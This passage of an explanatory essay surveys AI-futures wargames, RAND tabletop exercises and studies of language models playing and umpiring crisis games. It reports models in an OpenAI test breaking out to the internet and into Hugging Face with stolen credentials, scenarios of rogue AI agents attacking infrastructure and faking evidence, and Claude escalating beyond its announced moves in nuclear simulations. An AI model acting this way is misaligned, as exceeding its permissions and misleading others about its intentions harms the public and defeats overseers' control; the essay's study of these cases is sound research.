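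### Hurried rulings and bigger games

A free-form game needs an umpire with time to think, and the AI Futures exercises allow little. One player wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies, but felt that the umpire had time only for quick improvised decisions. If a dozen players share a half-hour turn equally, the umpire has two and a half minutes for each, even if nobody spends time negotiating. The same player had tried a similar game that lasted an hour and a half, and thought it taught about as much as the AI Futures game, which took more than six hours. If others agree, organisers could play four short games in the time of one long one and use the later ones to test fixes for problems found in the earlier ones.

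Adding players makes the umpire's problem worse. The Endgame, designed by D. Scott Phoenix, had about 40 players and three rounds at a trial in Berkeley. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who attended, describes the difficulties. Only the umpire's discretion limited how much a team could do in a turn, so players couldn't tell whether they could build one chip factory or ten. Some were unsure whether the three-person AI team represented a superintelligence or human criminals using a stolen one. The three players representing the public complained for two rounds and then tried to overthrow the American government, and the game ended without settling whether they had succeeded.

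The designer wants a second version to limit teams by their chip factories, infrastructure, computing power, skilled staff and money. The umpire could then quickly reject impossible moves and leave more time for interesting ones. The AI team would begin as spectators and gain abilities as companies released better models. The other teams wouldn't know how capable it had become, so the danger would grow without their noticing, as it might in reality. The designer would still have to decide what the AI gains at each step.

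Software could take over some of the work of playing and running these games. The AI Futures Project has sought a developer for an online version of its wargame, with language models in the other roles, and hopes millions of people will play it, according to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. An AI umpire already rules on all five teams' secret actions together in a game from Contrary Research.

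A reader of the designer's plans suggested that an online audience could play the AI together, while the human teams in the room had only a few minutes to talk. A thousand people could investigate many lines of attack at once and would include specialists no organiser would think to invite. They might still miss what a superintelligence would see, and someone would have to choose among their suggestions. But they would describe each attack they proposed, so the human teams would know what they had to fix.

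## Crisis exercises for governments, companies and campaigners

Few senior officials can spare six hours for a game, but many will attend a short tabletop exercise, in which they discuss a crisis the organisers have written beforehand. Players in RAND's Day After AGI series, which uses this format, have found many gaps in American preparations for an AI disaster. But no opponent tries to defeat the fixes they suggest, so the exercises are better evidence that the gaps exist than that the fixes would work.

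### Two hours in a prepared crisis

The name comes from "The Day After . . .", a method RAND used to study nuclear proliferation and later information warfare, as RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains. In the AI version, ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned department but doesn't have to imitate its head.

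An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. The second turn begins with an "inject", a new development that usually makes the crisis worse, and ends with the players reassessing their earlier advice. In some sessions they also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

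Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then look for the judgements the players' advice depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the playbooks (plans prepared in advance) they wanted. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) justify this approach in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* by arguing that the effects of artificial general intelligence are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance, so it will probably make much of its policy during crises.

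### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and American intelligence reports similar attacks around the world. At first nobody knows who is responsible, but a week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attacks. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

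In the first turn, the response that players preferred depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspect | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI spreading | Essential partner |

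The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking China for close cooperation against a rogue AI. Waiting for proof was also uncomfortable, because players who feared more attacks leaned towards aggressive action. In every session, several players wanted the government to invest in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks.

They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible. These included stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plans for disabling dangerous robots and vehicles. Some of these don't seem to fit the label. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital or a bank, and the players said they didn't know what side effects their emergency measures would have. Strengthening defences before a crisis fits better.

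The results are weaker evidence about officials than the setting suggests. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth session consisted entirely of officials. The scenario also influenced the answers. It described a government already considering military action and a shutdown of digital systems, so it isn't surprising that all four groups asked for better ways to shut systems down.

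### Other scenarios

Players' prior beliefs mattered just as much in Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Some players might have changed their advice if they had evidence about whether the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage, but the exercise couldn't provide that evidence.

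In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 people took part in ten sessions, and that the capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

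RAND and its partners ran a different scenario with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet members. In it, criminals were carrying out large numbers of cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. According to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), this release removed the leverage that governments had in the first turn.

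That inject works like a counterplan written in advance. An official who planned to control the danger by pressuring FlowGPT's developer would see the plan fail when the new model arrives. But the model arrives whatever the officials decide, so a plan with a different weakness might never be challenged.

### Repairs that nobody attacked

In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted to coordinate with companies, foreign governments and civil society on a large scale. Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need. A live player controlling the AI could have cut the lines or sent false orders over them, and the other three groups would have had to find another way to communicate.

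An opponent would also have attacked the players' preferred fix, faster attribution. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials initially think it 40 per cent likely that China is responsible, 40 per cent that a rogue AI is, and 20 per cent that terrorists are. Their investigators name the right culprit 90 per cent of the time and split their errors equally between the other two. If the investigators name China, officials can be 92 per cent sure that China is responsible. But if a rogue AI can plant evidence that makes the investigators blame China half the time when the AI is responsible, the same finding leaves officials only 63 per cent sure. A government about to risk a war over such a finding should therefore first ask a red team to test whether the evidence could be faked.

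The European officials wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, because they had spent much of the exercise debating that question. Even with an agreed threshold, officials might argue about whether an incident had reached it, as Schelling's players argued about the stages of a crisis. Criminals who knew the threshold might also keep each attack just below it.

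Smith and colleagues planned to repeat Robot Insurgency with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as rapid attribution, and possibly with playbooks for players to criticise. This would show whether officials could use the capabilities and might improve the playbooks. Testing whether an adversary could defeat them would require someone to play the adversary.

### Opponents who respond

Organisers can easily assign someone to play the adversary. In a simulation that the Institute for Security and Technology ran in Washington in April 2025, some participants played China while others played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. They had to respond to ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, then to signs of foreign interference, and then to a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. The institute's *Responding to the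 Unknown* (2025) quotes a participant who said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every case. The institute describes the events that its organisers introduced but not how the participants playing China responded, so it's hard to tell how much difference those participants made.

The effect of an opponent is easier to see in a July 2026 exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Members of two U.S. House committees defended American transport during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations, played China. Each side distributed tokens among ten targets and won a target by placing three more tokens there than its opponent.

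CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes three moves. The Americans first spread their defences widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. The Americans then protected the main transport sites but left commercial services exposed. The agent attacked the ports again, along with the logistics software and IT services that connect shippers with the military. In the third move, it turned to undefended AI systems that schedule cargo, corrupting the data people used to make decisions. The game showed the legislators that their own choices had made this attack attractive, which they couldn't have learned from a scripted attack on cargo software.

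The rules may have helped the agent, though. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the attacker sees the defence before moving. However the defender arranges its tokens, the five weakest of the ten targets have at most 15 in total. The attacker needs three more than the defender to win each target, so its 30 tokens are always enough to win those five. Organisers could let the Americans hide part of their defence to test how much of the agent's success came from adapting.

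CSIS wants Congress to test bills against such an agent while drafting them. Congress could start with a bill that would require a "kill switch" on advanced AI. The idea has support from both parties, although experts doubt that anyone could switch off every AI system. A red team could look for copies of an AI that the switch would miss, or try to use the switch to shut down an American company.

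### Animal advocates in a race for AGI

In the animal welfare game in Warsaw, movement leaders played the campaigners' opponents as well as the campaigners. Some played governments, AI companies and meat producers, while others played advocates, funders and the media. They had three hours for four rounds. The scenario began in January 2029 with China introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa.

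The advocates' usual methods mostly failed. Sentient Futures reports that large campaigns in Africa had little effect on consumers because Golden Wing chicken was cheap and easy to get. An undercover investigation in China also failed. When the European Union blocked imports of the chicken, China offered a cage-free version. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until American laboratories developed AGI. By then the strikers had become replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them.

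The meat industry also lobbied against the movement itself. The American government then revoked or froze some groups' non-profit status, and major funders stopped supporting animal rights organisations. Welfare and rights groups had formed a coalition early, which helped them survive. This suggests that before a campaign threatens a powerful industry, it should prepare to lose its legal status and main donors. The strike suggests that AI workers should use their bargaining power while companies still need them, and try to win commitments that will last after that power is gone.

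Four rounds left little time for campaigns that take years to work, so the game was a poor test of slower methods. One player called the animal organisations "woefully underprepared" and thought such games could be useful once the movement had strategies to test. If it ran the game again, Sentient Futures would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

Its own proposals now need to be tested against an opponent. One is that advocates appeal to food security, since several governments in the game invested in alternatives to meat when war seemed likely. But China used much the same argument to promote Golden Wing. In a rerun, the meat companies could claim that cheap chicken is the best protection against hunger, and the advocates would need a reply.

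### Why organisers still write scripts

Scripted exercises are short and need no preparation, which makes it easier to recruit busy people and repeat a scenario with different groups. Rich Girven of RAND wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios in the previous year, more than the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in almost four years. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Short exercises also fit into events that senior people already attend. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) ran one on AI and biological threats for senior international leaders at the Munich Security Conference.

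A fixed script also makes the groups' advice easier to compare. Every group faces the same crisis, so differences in their advice can't come from one group having had a cleverer opponent. Repeating the exercise brings in ideas that a single group would miss, such as the warning about telecommunications, though four sessions are far too few to be sure of finding them all.

Girven says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". That is a reasonable defence of a script that turns out to be wrong, because officials can still learn whom to call and which powers they lack. But it doesn't answer the objection that they may leave with a plan an enemy could easily defeat.

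Organisers could add an opponent and still take only two hours of each official's time. After one group has made its plan, two or three specialists could spend an afternoon working out how to defeat it. Their attack would become the second turn for the next group, which would start with the first group's plan. The crisis would then develop in response to a real plan. Groups would no longer face the same events, though, so it would be best to run the fixed version a few times first.

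The main visible result of the exercises so far has been more research. The Institute for Security and Technology intended to use its simulation in a study of human oversight of AI. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises to examine what businesses and civil society can do about AI risks. Effects on government plans would be harder to see, since officials may keep those plans secret.

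### Companies preparing for a backlash

AI companies have taken part in government exercises since at least June 2024. That month, more than 50 experts, including officials from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, spent four hours on a simulated AI security incident that the US cybersecurity agency CISA organised, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA didn't disclose the scenario.

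By October 2026, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing what would happen to them after a disaster. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that they expected a large cyberattack to cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and to turn the public further against the companies. Their planners assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would quickly try to shut down AI, but would struggle because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and anyone can already download many capable models.

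OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has said publicly whether anyone in these sessions plays an angry legislator or a victim. Company staff might find those parts as hard to play as American officials found the Soviets.

The preparations mainly involve educating members of Congress. Executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a catastrophe. Anyone who wants different laws therefore has a reason to draft them before the disaster too, because the companies' proposal may otherwise be the only one ready when the public gets angry. They also have a reason to run exercises in which someone plays the companies' lobbyists.

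### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models taking a cybersecurity test had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to CSIS, they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to achieve the goal of the test. The incident resembles Robot Insurgency on a small scale, but the models' motive was known and OpenAI itself identified the models responsible. It is therefore closer to the European officials' concern that governments know only what developers choose to tell them. In such a case, a duty to report would help, as would better forensic tools.

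Attribution was more complicated in a campaign against South Korean financial organisations. According to Curi, a hacker from China allegedly stole data from tens of thousands of bank customers with tools that used Chinese AI models, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. RAND's players had mostly discussed China, terrorists and a rogue AI as suspects. A single criminal who uses models from two countries doesn't fit any of these, and tracing the attack to China would not show that the Chinese government was involved.

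Players had also complained that there was no response plan. In October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation and detection to response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue in *Train as you fight* (2026) that government agencies need realistic exercises, in addition to response plans and checklists, to find their blind spots before an attack.

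All four Robot Insurgency groups had wanted a back channel to China. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The exercises may not have influenced this decision, since real incidents had already given both governments enough reason to make it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face a crisis.

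The other side also has to believe the messages sent through a channel. If Chinese officials called to say that an AI had escaped and that their government had not ordered the attack, the Americans would know that they would say the same thing if the government had ordered it. In a scripted exercise, the organisers can tell the American players that the call is honest. In a live game, the American players would have to decide for themselves, and the Chinese team would have to find some proof to offer.

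## Games played and judged by language models

An organiser who can't find anyone to play the opponent can now use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models can also umpire a game and analyse it afterwards, so a game can run without any people. Researchers have learned a good deal about how aggressively models play, but much less about whether they come up with good strategies.

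### A model in every seat

In Snow Globe, the software that Hogan and Brennen wrote, language models can fill every role. Each model player reads the record of the game so far and a short description of its character, then states what it does in response. The description affects the answer. In an exercise about information technology, a player described as a lawyer was more likely to mention legal compliance, while one described as a data scientist was more likely to raise concerns about training data. On a team, each member gives an answer and a designated leader combines them.

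The umpire is also a model. It receives the plans that each side wrote without seeing the other's, and describes what happens over the next month or year. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the three words "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions was enough to produce plausible events that no player had ordered. After the game, the umpire acts as the analyst and answers questions about the record, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer or what lesson to draw from the game. A person can take over the role of any player or the umpire through a web page.

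Snow Globe can give each player a separate, incomplete record, so two copies of one model can play each other without access to each other's secrets. A lone analyst who plays both sides knows the secrets of both. In the data-centre example, the copy playing the government would be told only that its inspectors had found nothing, and would have to work out why. But both copies learned from the same text, so they are likely to miss the same moves.

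Umpiring is perhaps the hardest job for a model. When Snow Globe's umpire rules poorly, it has usually repeated itself from one move to the next or departed from the players' plans, often by inventing new plans for them. For example, a team playing a company might read that it had bribed an inspector when it had only leased a second building. Someone should therefore check every ruling against the moves the players submitted.

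The US armed forces are already trying such tools. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. The Air Force used an AI-enabled system called WarMatrix in a two-week wargame with more than 150 participants, which finished in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026).

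### What hundreds of runs add

HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about an AI incident, takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more. Snow Globe plays it in under a minute on an ordinary graphics card. At that speed, an organiser could run 299 games in about five hours. If nobody made a particular move in any of them, the organiser could be fairly sure that it would occur in at most 1 per cent of games. But that limit would apply only to the model and prompt used, so it would be better to use models from several developers.

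Repetition is more useful for finding out what happens when an organiser changes only one thing. Hogan and Brennen did this with a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, over a province they both want. They gave each leader a persona, either a "dove" told to avoid war at all costs or a "hawk" told to pursue the national interest even if it meant starting a war. They ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, 4 times when only Crimsonia had a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be luck, but the jump to 14 is too large to be luck.

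Because model runs are cheap, planners could also make the cycle of plan and counterplan much more thorough. A planner could ask several models for 500 ways around the data-centre register, remove the duplicates, and have an engineer mark the ones that would work. After each repair, the software could retry every attack on the list, a check that a tired team might well skip. This is close to the double-oracle procedure, except that nobody can be sure a model has found the best possible reply.

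### Nuclear crises without people

The first studies of language models in wargames mostly examined how aggressive the models were. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models act for invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that most models in that study escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

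Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. They imitated a team poorly because the simulated players agreed with one another to a farcical degree. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

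Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran much longer games for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move publicly and secretly chose its real one from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

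At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of moves.

Schelling's cautious officials may have made some plans look safer than they were. Models that never concede could have the opposite effect, because a real government under pressure might accept a compromise that no model would offer.

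### The model, the prompt or the umpire

Researchers disagree about where this aggression comes from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training text, which they think contains a lot of reasoning about coercion and nuclear war and comparatively few examples of backing down.

Payne's results partly support them, because different models behaved very differently in the same crisis. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear posturing. This was the only one of the 21 games without nuclear use. Snow Globe's developers found that a small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards negotiation when its persona called for something else.

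In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI players escalate because of their instructions. In their game, Red and Blue were nuclear powers with an old border dispute. At first the players set their own goals, and the crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still avoided war, this time with no demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons heavily only when Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

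League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that they can't rule out the training-text explanation. If "a few" means three, a version with no nuclear attacks is compatible with attacks in up to 63 per cent of such games. But Snow Globe's results are in the same direction and come from 20 runs per combination. Hogan and Brennen treated their hawks and doves as personalities, but these personas were instructions about goals. That may be why they made a difference when descriptions of character, such as Lamparth's pacifists and sociopaths, had not.

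A game about the Arctic also suggests that instructions affect how a model plays. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia in November 2025 against people from NATO countries. The prompt included a penalty for escalation, and ChatGPT never launched a nuclear attack or directly threatened one.

| Game | Moves | Goals and incentives | Nuclear weapons |
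|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, 21 games | Chosen from 30 options | Set by the scenario, with a deadline in 12 games | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Free-form | Players set their own goals | Demonstrations at most |
| League and Dawson, third version | Free-form | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Heavy use |
| Wolfe, one game | Free-form | Russian priorities, with a penalty for escalation | No direct threats |

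The games in this table differ in too many ways to show what effect a deadline has. Payne's games make a better comparison, because the same three models played with and without deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude escalated to about the same high level in both. A prompt that greatly changes one model's behaviour may therefore have little effect on another's, and a study that tests a single model can't show how AI models in general behave under a deadline. Payne adds that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

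Wording may also have subtler effects. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asks whether a prompt in another language can make a model more restrained, because each language has its own cultural associations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research in which models' answers to opinion surveys changed with the wording of the question and became closer to random when the researchers shuffled the options.

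The umpire and the rules can also produce escalation that no player intended. Payne's software occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider but limited campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne's rules also gave every game a winner, so a model had little to gain from a compromise that left both countries standing. Rules like these might also discourage people from compromising. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites research on older wargames that used computers but no language models. With computer assistance, play became more rational, but nuclear use also increased.

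To separate the three causes, researchers would have to vary them in the same experiment. Testing two models, with and without an explicit objective, under a fixed rulebook or a free umpire, gives eight combinations. Fifty games of each, or 400 in all, would easily distinguish a 30 per cent rate of nuclear use from a 60 per cent one. No organiser could recruit enough officials for 400 games, but running them with models would be a modest project. League and Dawson propose a research programme of this kind because they think most wargames presented as analytic have had too few runs and too few controls.

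### An umpire that disagrees with itself

Daniel Epstein of the Long Game Project, which runs exercises with AI umpires, has measured how much the umpire matters. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein 2026) uses 378 actions from nine games about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The players in these games follow a script and state each action's odds of success, which the umpire turns into a target for a 20-sided die, sometimes with a bonus. Epstein had AI umpires rule on the same actions again but kept the original die rolls, so an outcome could change only if the ruling did.

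In one case a player gave an action a 60 per cent chance, and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to use its own judgement, it set a target of 12 with no bonus, and the same action failed.

AI umpires were much less consistent when they had no rule to start from. Epstein ran two models twice on the same actions. When the models started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it, Anthropic's Opus 5 changed 3 per cent of outcomes on the second run and Gemini changed 6 per cent. When they set the target themselves, those shares rose to 16 and 14 per cent. Switching to the other model changed the outcome in only about 3 percentage points more cases than running the same model again. How much freedom an organiser gives an AI umpire therefore probably matters more than which model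 they use.

This instability doesn't show in the total number of successes. Under the rulebook, 271 of the 378 actions succeeded, and under a panel of four models from different developers, 279 did. The panel changed the outcome of 40 actions, but most of the changes cancelled out in the total.

A game's conclusion seems more likely to stay the same under a different umpire when it rests on more rulings. One storyline, in which a new generation of AI agents takes up the work of its predecessors, rested on 15 rulings. It happened in 6 of the 9 games under the rulebook, but in all 9 under the panel. The adoption of a safety condition for future agents rested on 190 rulings and happened in all 9 games the first time each umpire judged them.

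A plan's success in a wargame can easily depend on one ruling, such as whether inspectors notice a company's second site. If an AI umpire decides this freely, there may be roughly a one in seven chance that it would decide differently on another run. The organiser can ask for the crucial ruling ten times and report the split. Asking the umpire how sure it is may not help. The members of Epstein's panel could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 rulings, and disagreement among them did not predict which outcomes would change.

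Epstein didn't have people judge the same actions, so human umpires may be no more consistent than language models. The study also has no correct answers to compare the rulings with. An umpire that always followed a wrong rulebook would be perfectly consistent, so a specialist should still review the rulings that decide whether a plan fails.

### Playing Russia, and playing a person

The Arctic game is the most fully described case of a language model facing human opponents. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries had to respond to a scenario in which Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. ChatGPT 4.0 chose Russia's moves over five turns. Its prompt required it to weigh national priorities, the interests of Russian institutions and the risk of escalation before each decision.

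It was good at finding moves that divided the allies. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that showed the boarding as an attack. Some players wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared that NATO would lose the argument in public. A planner could use this result now by agreeing with allies, before any boarding, on what evidence to publish and who will publish it.

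ChatGPT also made mistakes that could mislead a less expert group. It cited a 1974 treaty on safety at sea to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone", but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty provides for no such zones. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. The game master was supposed to catch obvious errors, but these reached the players.

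The specialists on Russia who reviewed the game found ChatGPT too logical and measured for the Kremlin. Its play lacked the sudden, disproportionate moves, the fear of humiliation and the readiness to play chicken that they expected of Russia's leaders. Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which rewarded caution and gave President Putin's circle the most weight but included nothing about his temperament. Players also found Russia's intentions hard to read because the prompt didn't require ChatGPT to compare its move with the alternatives. A future version could state an objective at the start, known to the game master, and require ChatGPT to explain why it rejected each alternative.

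Margo Cohen doubts that better prompts would be enough. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), she argues that people bring grudges, favourites and bad memories to a game, and that these quirks help wargames resemble real decisions. A model has no history with the facilitator. It also knows more than any official and doesn't forget things as people do, which Cohen thinks makes it a worse stand-in for one. She doubts that language models will ever be able to run a matrix game as a professional does.

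Her objection is strong when the purpose is to predict what particular people will do. The role-players in Green's experiments did well at that, and no comparable test exists for models playing the same roles. Lamparth's results with simulated pacifists and sociopaths suggest that a one-sentence description doesn't make a model act like a distinctive person, at least with the models of 2024. But human red teams also fall short here, since the Americans who played the Soviets in Schelling's games brought their own grudges and poor memories rather than Khrushchev's.

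A player's oddness matters less when the aim is to find weaknesses in a plan. Splitting a training run across several sites evades the government's register whether a resentful executive or a language model thought of it. In some games a grudge would even be a disadvantage, since a player who wants revenge on the facilitator may overlook the best attack.

Cohen also doubts that a model would keep secrets or respect the rules, and cites the break-in at Hugging Face. Secrecy is the easier problem, because a model can't reveal information that isn't in its own record. Rule-breaking is harder, because a red team needs an opponent that finds loopholes the designer overlooked, but only in the game's world and not in the computer that runs it. An organiser should therefore keep the model off the internet and have a person or separate software carry out its moves.

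### Whether the strategies are any good

These studies measure aggression, plausibility or the consistency of rulings, but none directly measures how new or how good the models' strategies are. The closest measure of quality is the win rate in Payne's tournament. Against the other models, Claude won 8 of 12 games, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4.

Those totals don't show how much a strategy's success depended on the situation. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three that had one. GPT-5.2's restraint invited attack when there was no deadline, but in the games with a deadline, its opponents had learned to expect restraint and weren't ready when it escalated near the end. Before losing one of these games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted restraint.

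When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, its caution led to 40 quiet turns, although one side slowly lost territory. Claude took advantage of the same caution and beat it three times. Someone who had tested a policy of restraint only through self-play would have missed how easily a bolder rival could exploit it.

Claude's opponents also missed a weakness in its play. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when its moves stayed at a low level of escalation, but at the level where nuclear use begins, 70 per cent of its moves went further than it had announced. The other models had this pattern in their records and never adjusted to it, so Claude won partly because its opposition was weak. A human player who noticed the pattern might have prepared for worse than Claude announced. Beating today's models is therefore not necessarily a demanding test of a plan.

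The only figure on novelty comes from a survey of people who played a Snow Globe game in April 2025. Six people played, with assistants that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a project by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, the organisation behind Snow Globe. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that three quarters of participants said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three quarters of six isn't a whole number, so probably only four people answered and three said yes. The survey didn't establish whether the suggestions were good, or whether a colleague would have made them too.

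AI players still have considerable advantages. They are available at any hour, they can play a bold or unpopular part with no career at risk, and they can supply some knowledge of shipping law or chip exports to a team that has no specialist. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that wider access would bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy. It would also help groups that can't afford a wargame, such as the animal advocates who had three hours to prepare for AGI. But the models may still give different users similar suggestions. When Brennan and colleagues tried to give each participant a personalised assistant, in a trial with the small Mistral model, the assistants behaved surprisingly alike.

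Models have also improved since most of these games. The models in Payne's tournament and the Arctic game are well behind the best models of late 2026, which should make fewer factual mistakes and may be better at exploiting an opponent's habits. But a stronger model wouldn't necessarily be less aggressive or act more like a real Russian president.

The Mindgame tournament may provide evidence of AI opponents' skill. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that selected US Marines and other service members will face an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, and will review their games with a tool that includes a language model. The scores, if the organisers publish them, will show how well the AI fights within the simulation, but not whether it can invent a move that the simulation doesn't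 allow for.

A short, inexpensive experiment could test how inventive the models are. A human red team, a lone analyst and several models would each spend a day attacking the same draft policy, such as the data-centre register. Engineers and lawyers would then judge the attacks without knowing who wrote them, marking which would work and which were new to them. If the models found most of what the people found, organisers could save human opponents for questions that depend on how a real government thinks.

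Officials can use a model's counterplans before that test is done, because a specialist can check each one on its merits. They should be much more careful with the rates at which models go to war. Payne believes that AI simulation could become a powerful policy tool, but only after researchers have calibrated it against human reasoning. Until then, an official who reads that a policy led to nuclear war in 95 per cent of simulated crises should ask what instructions the players had and whether the figure would be similar with a different model and umpire.
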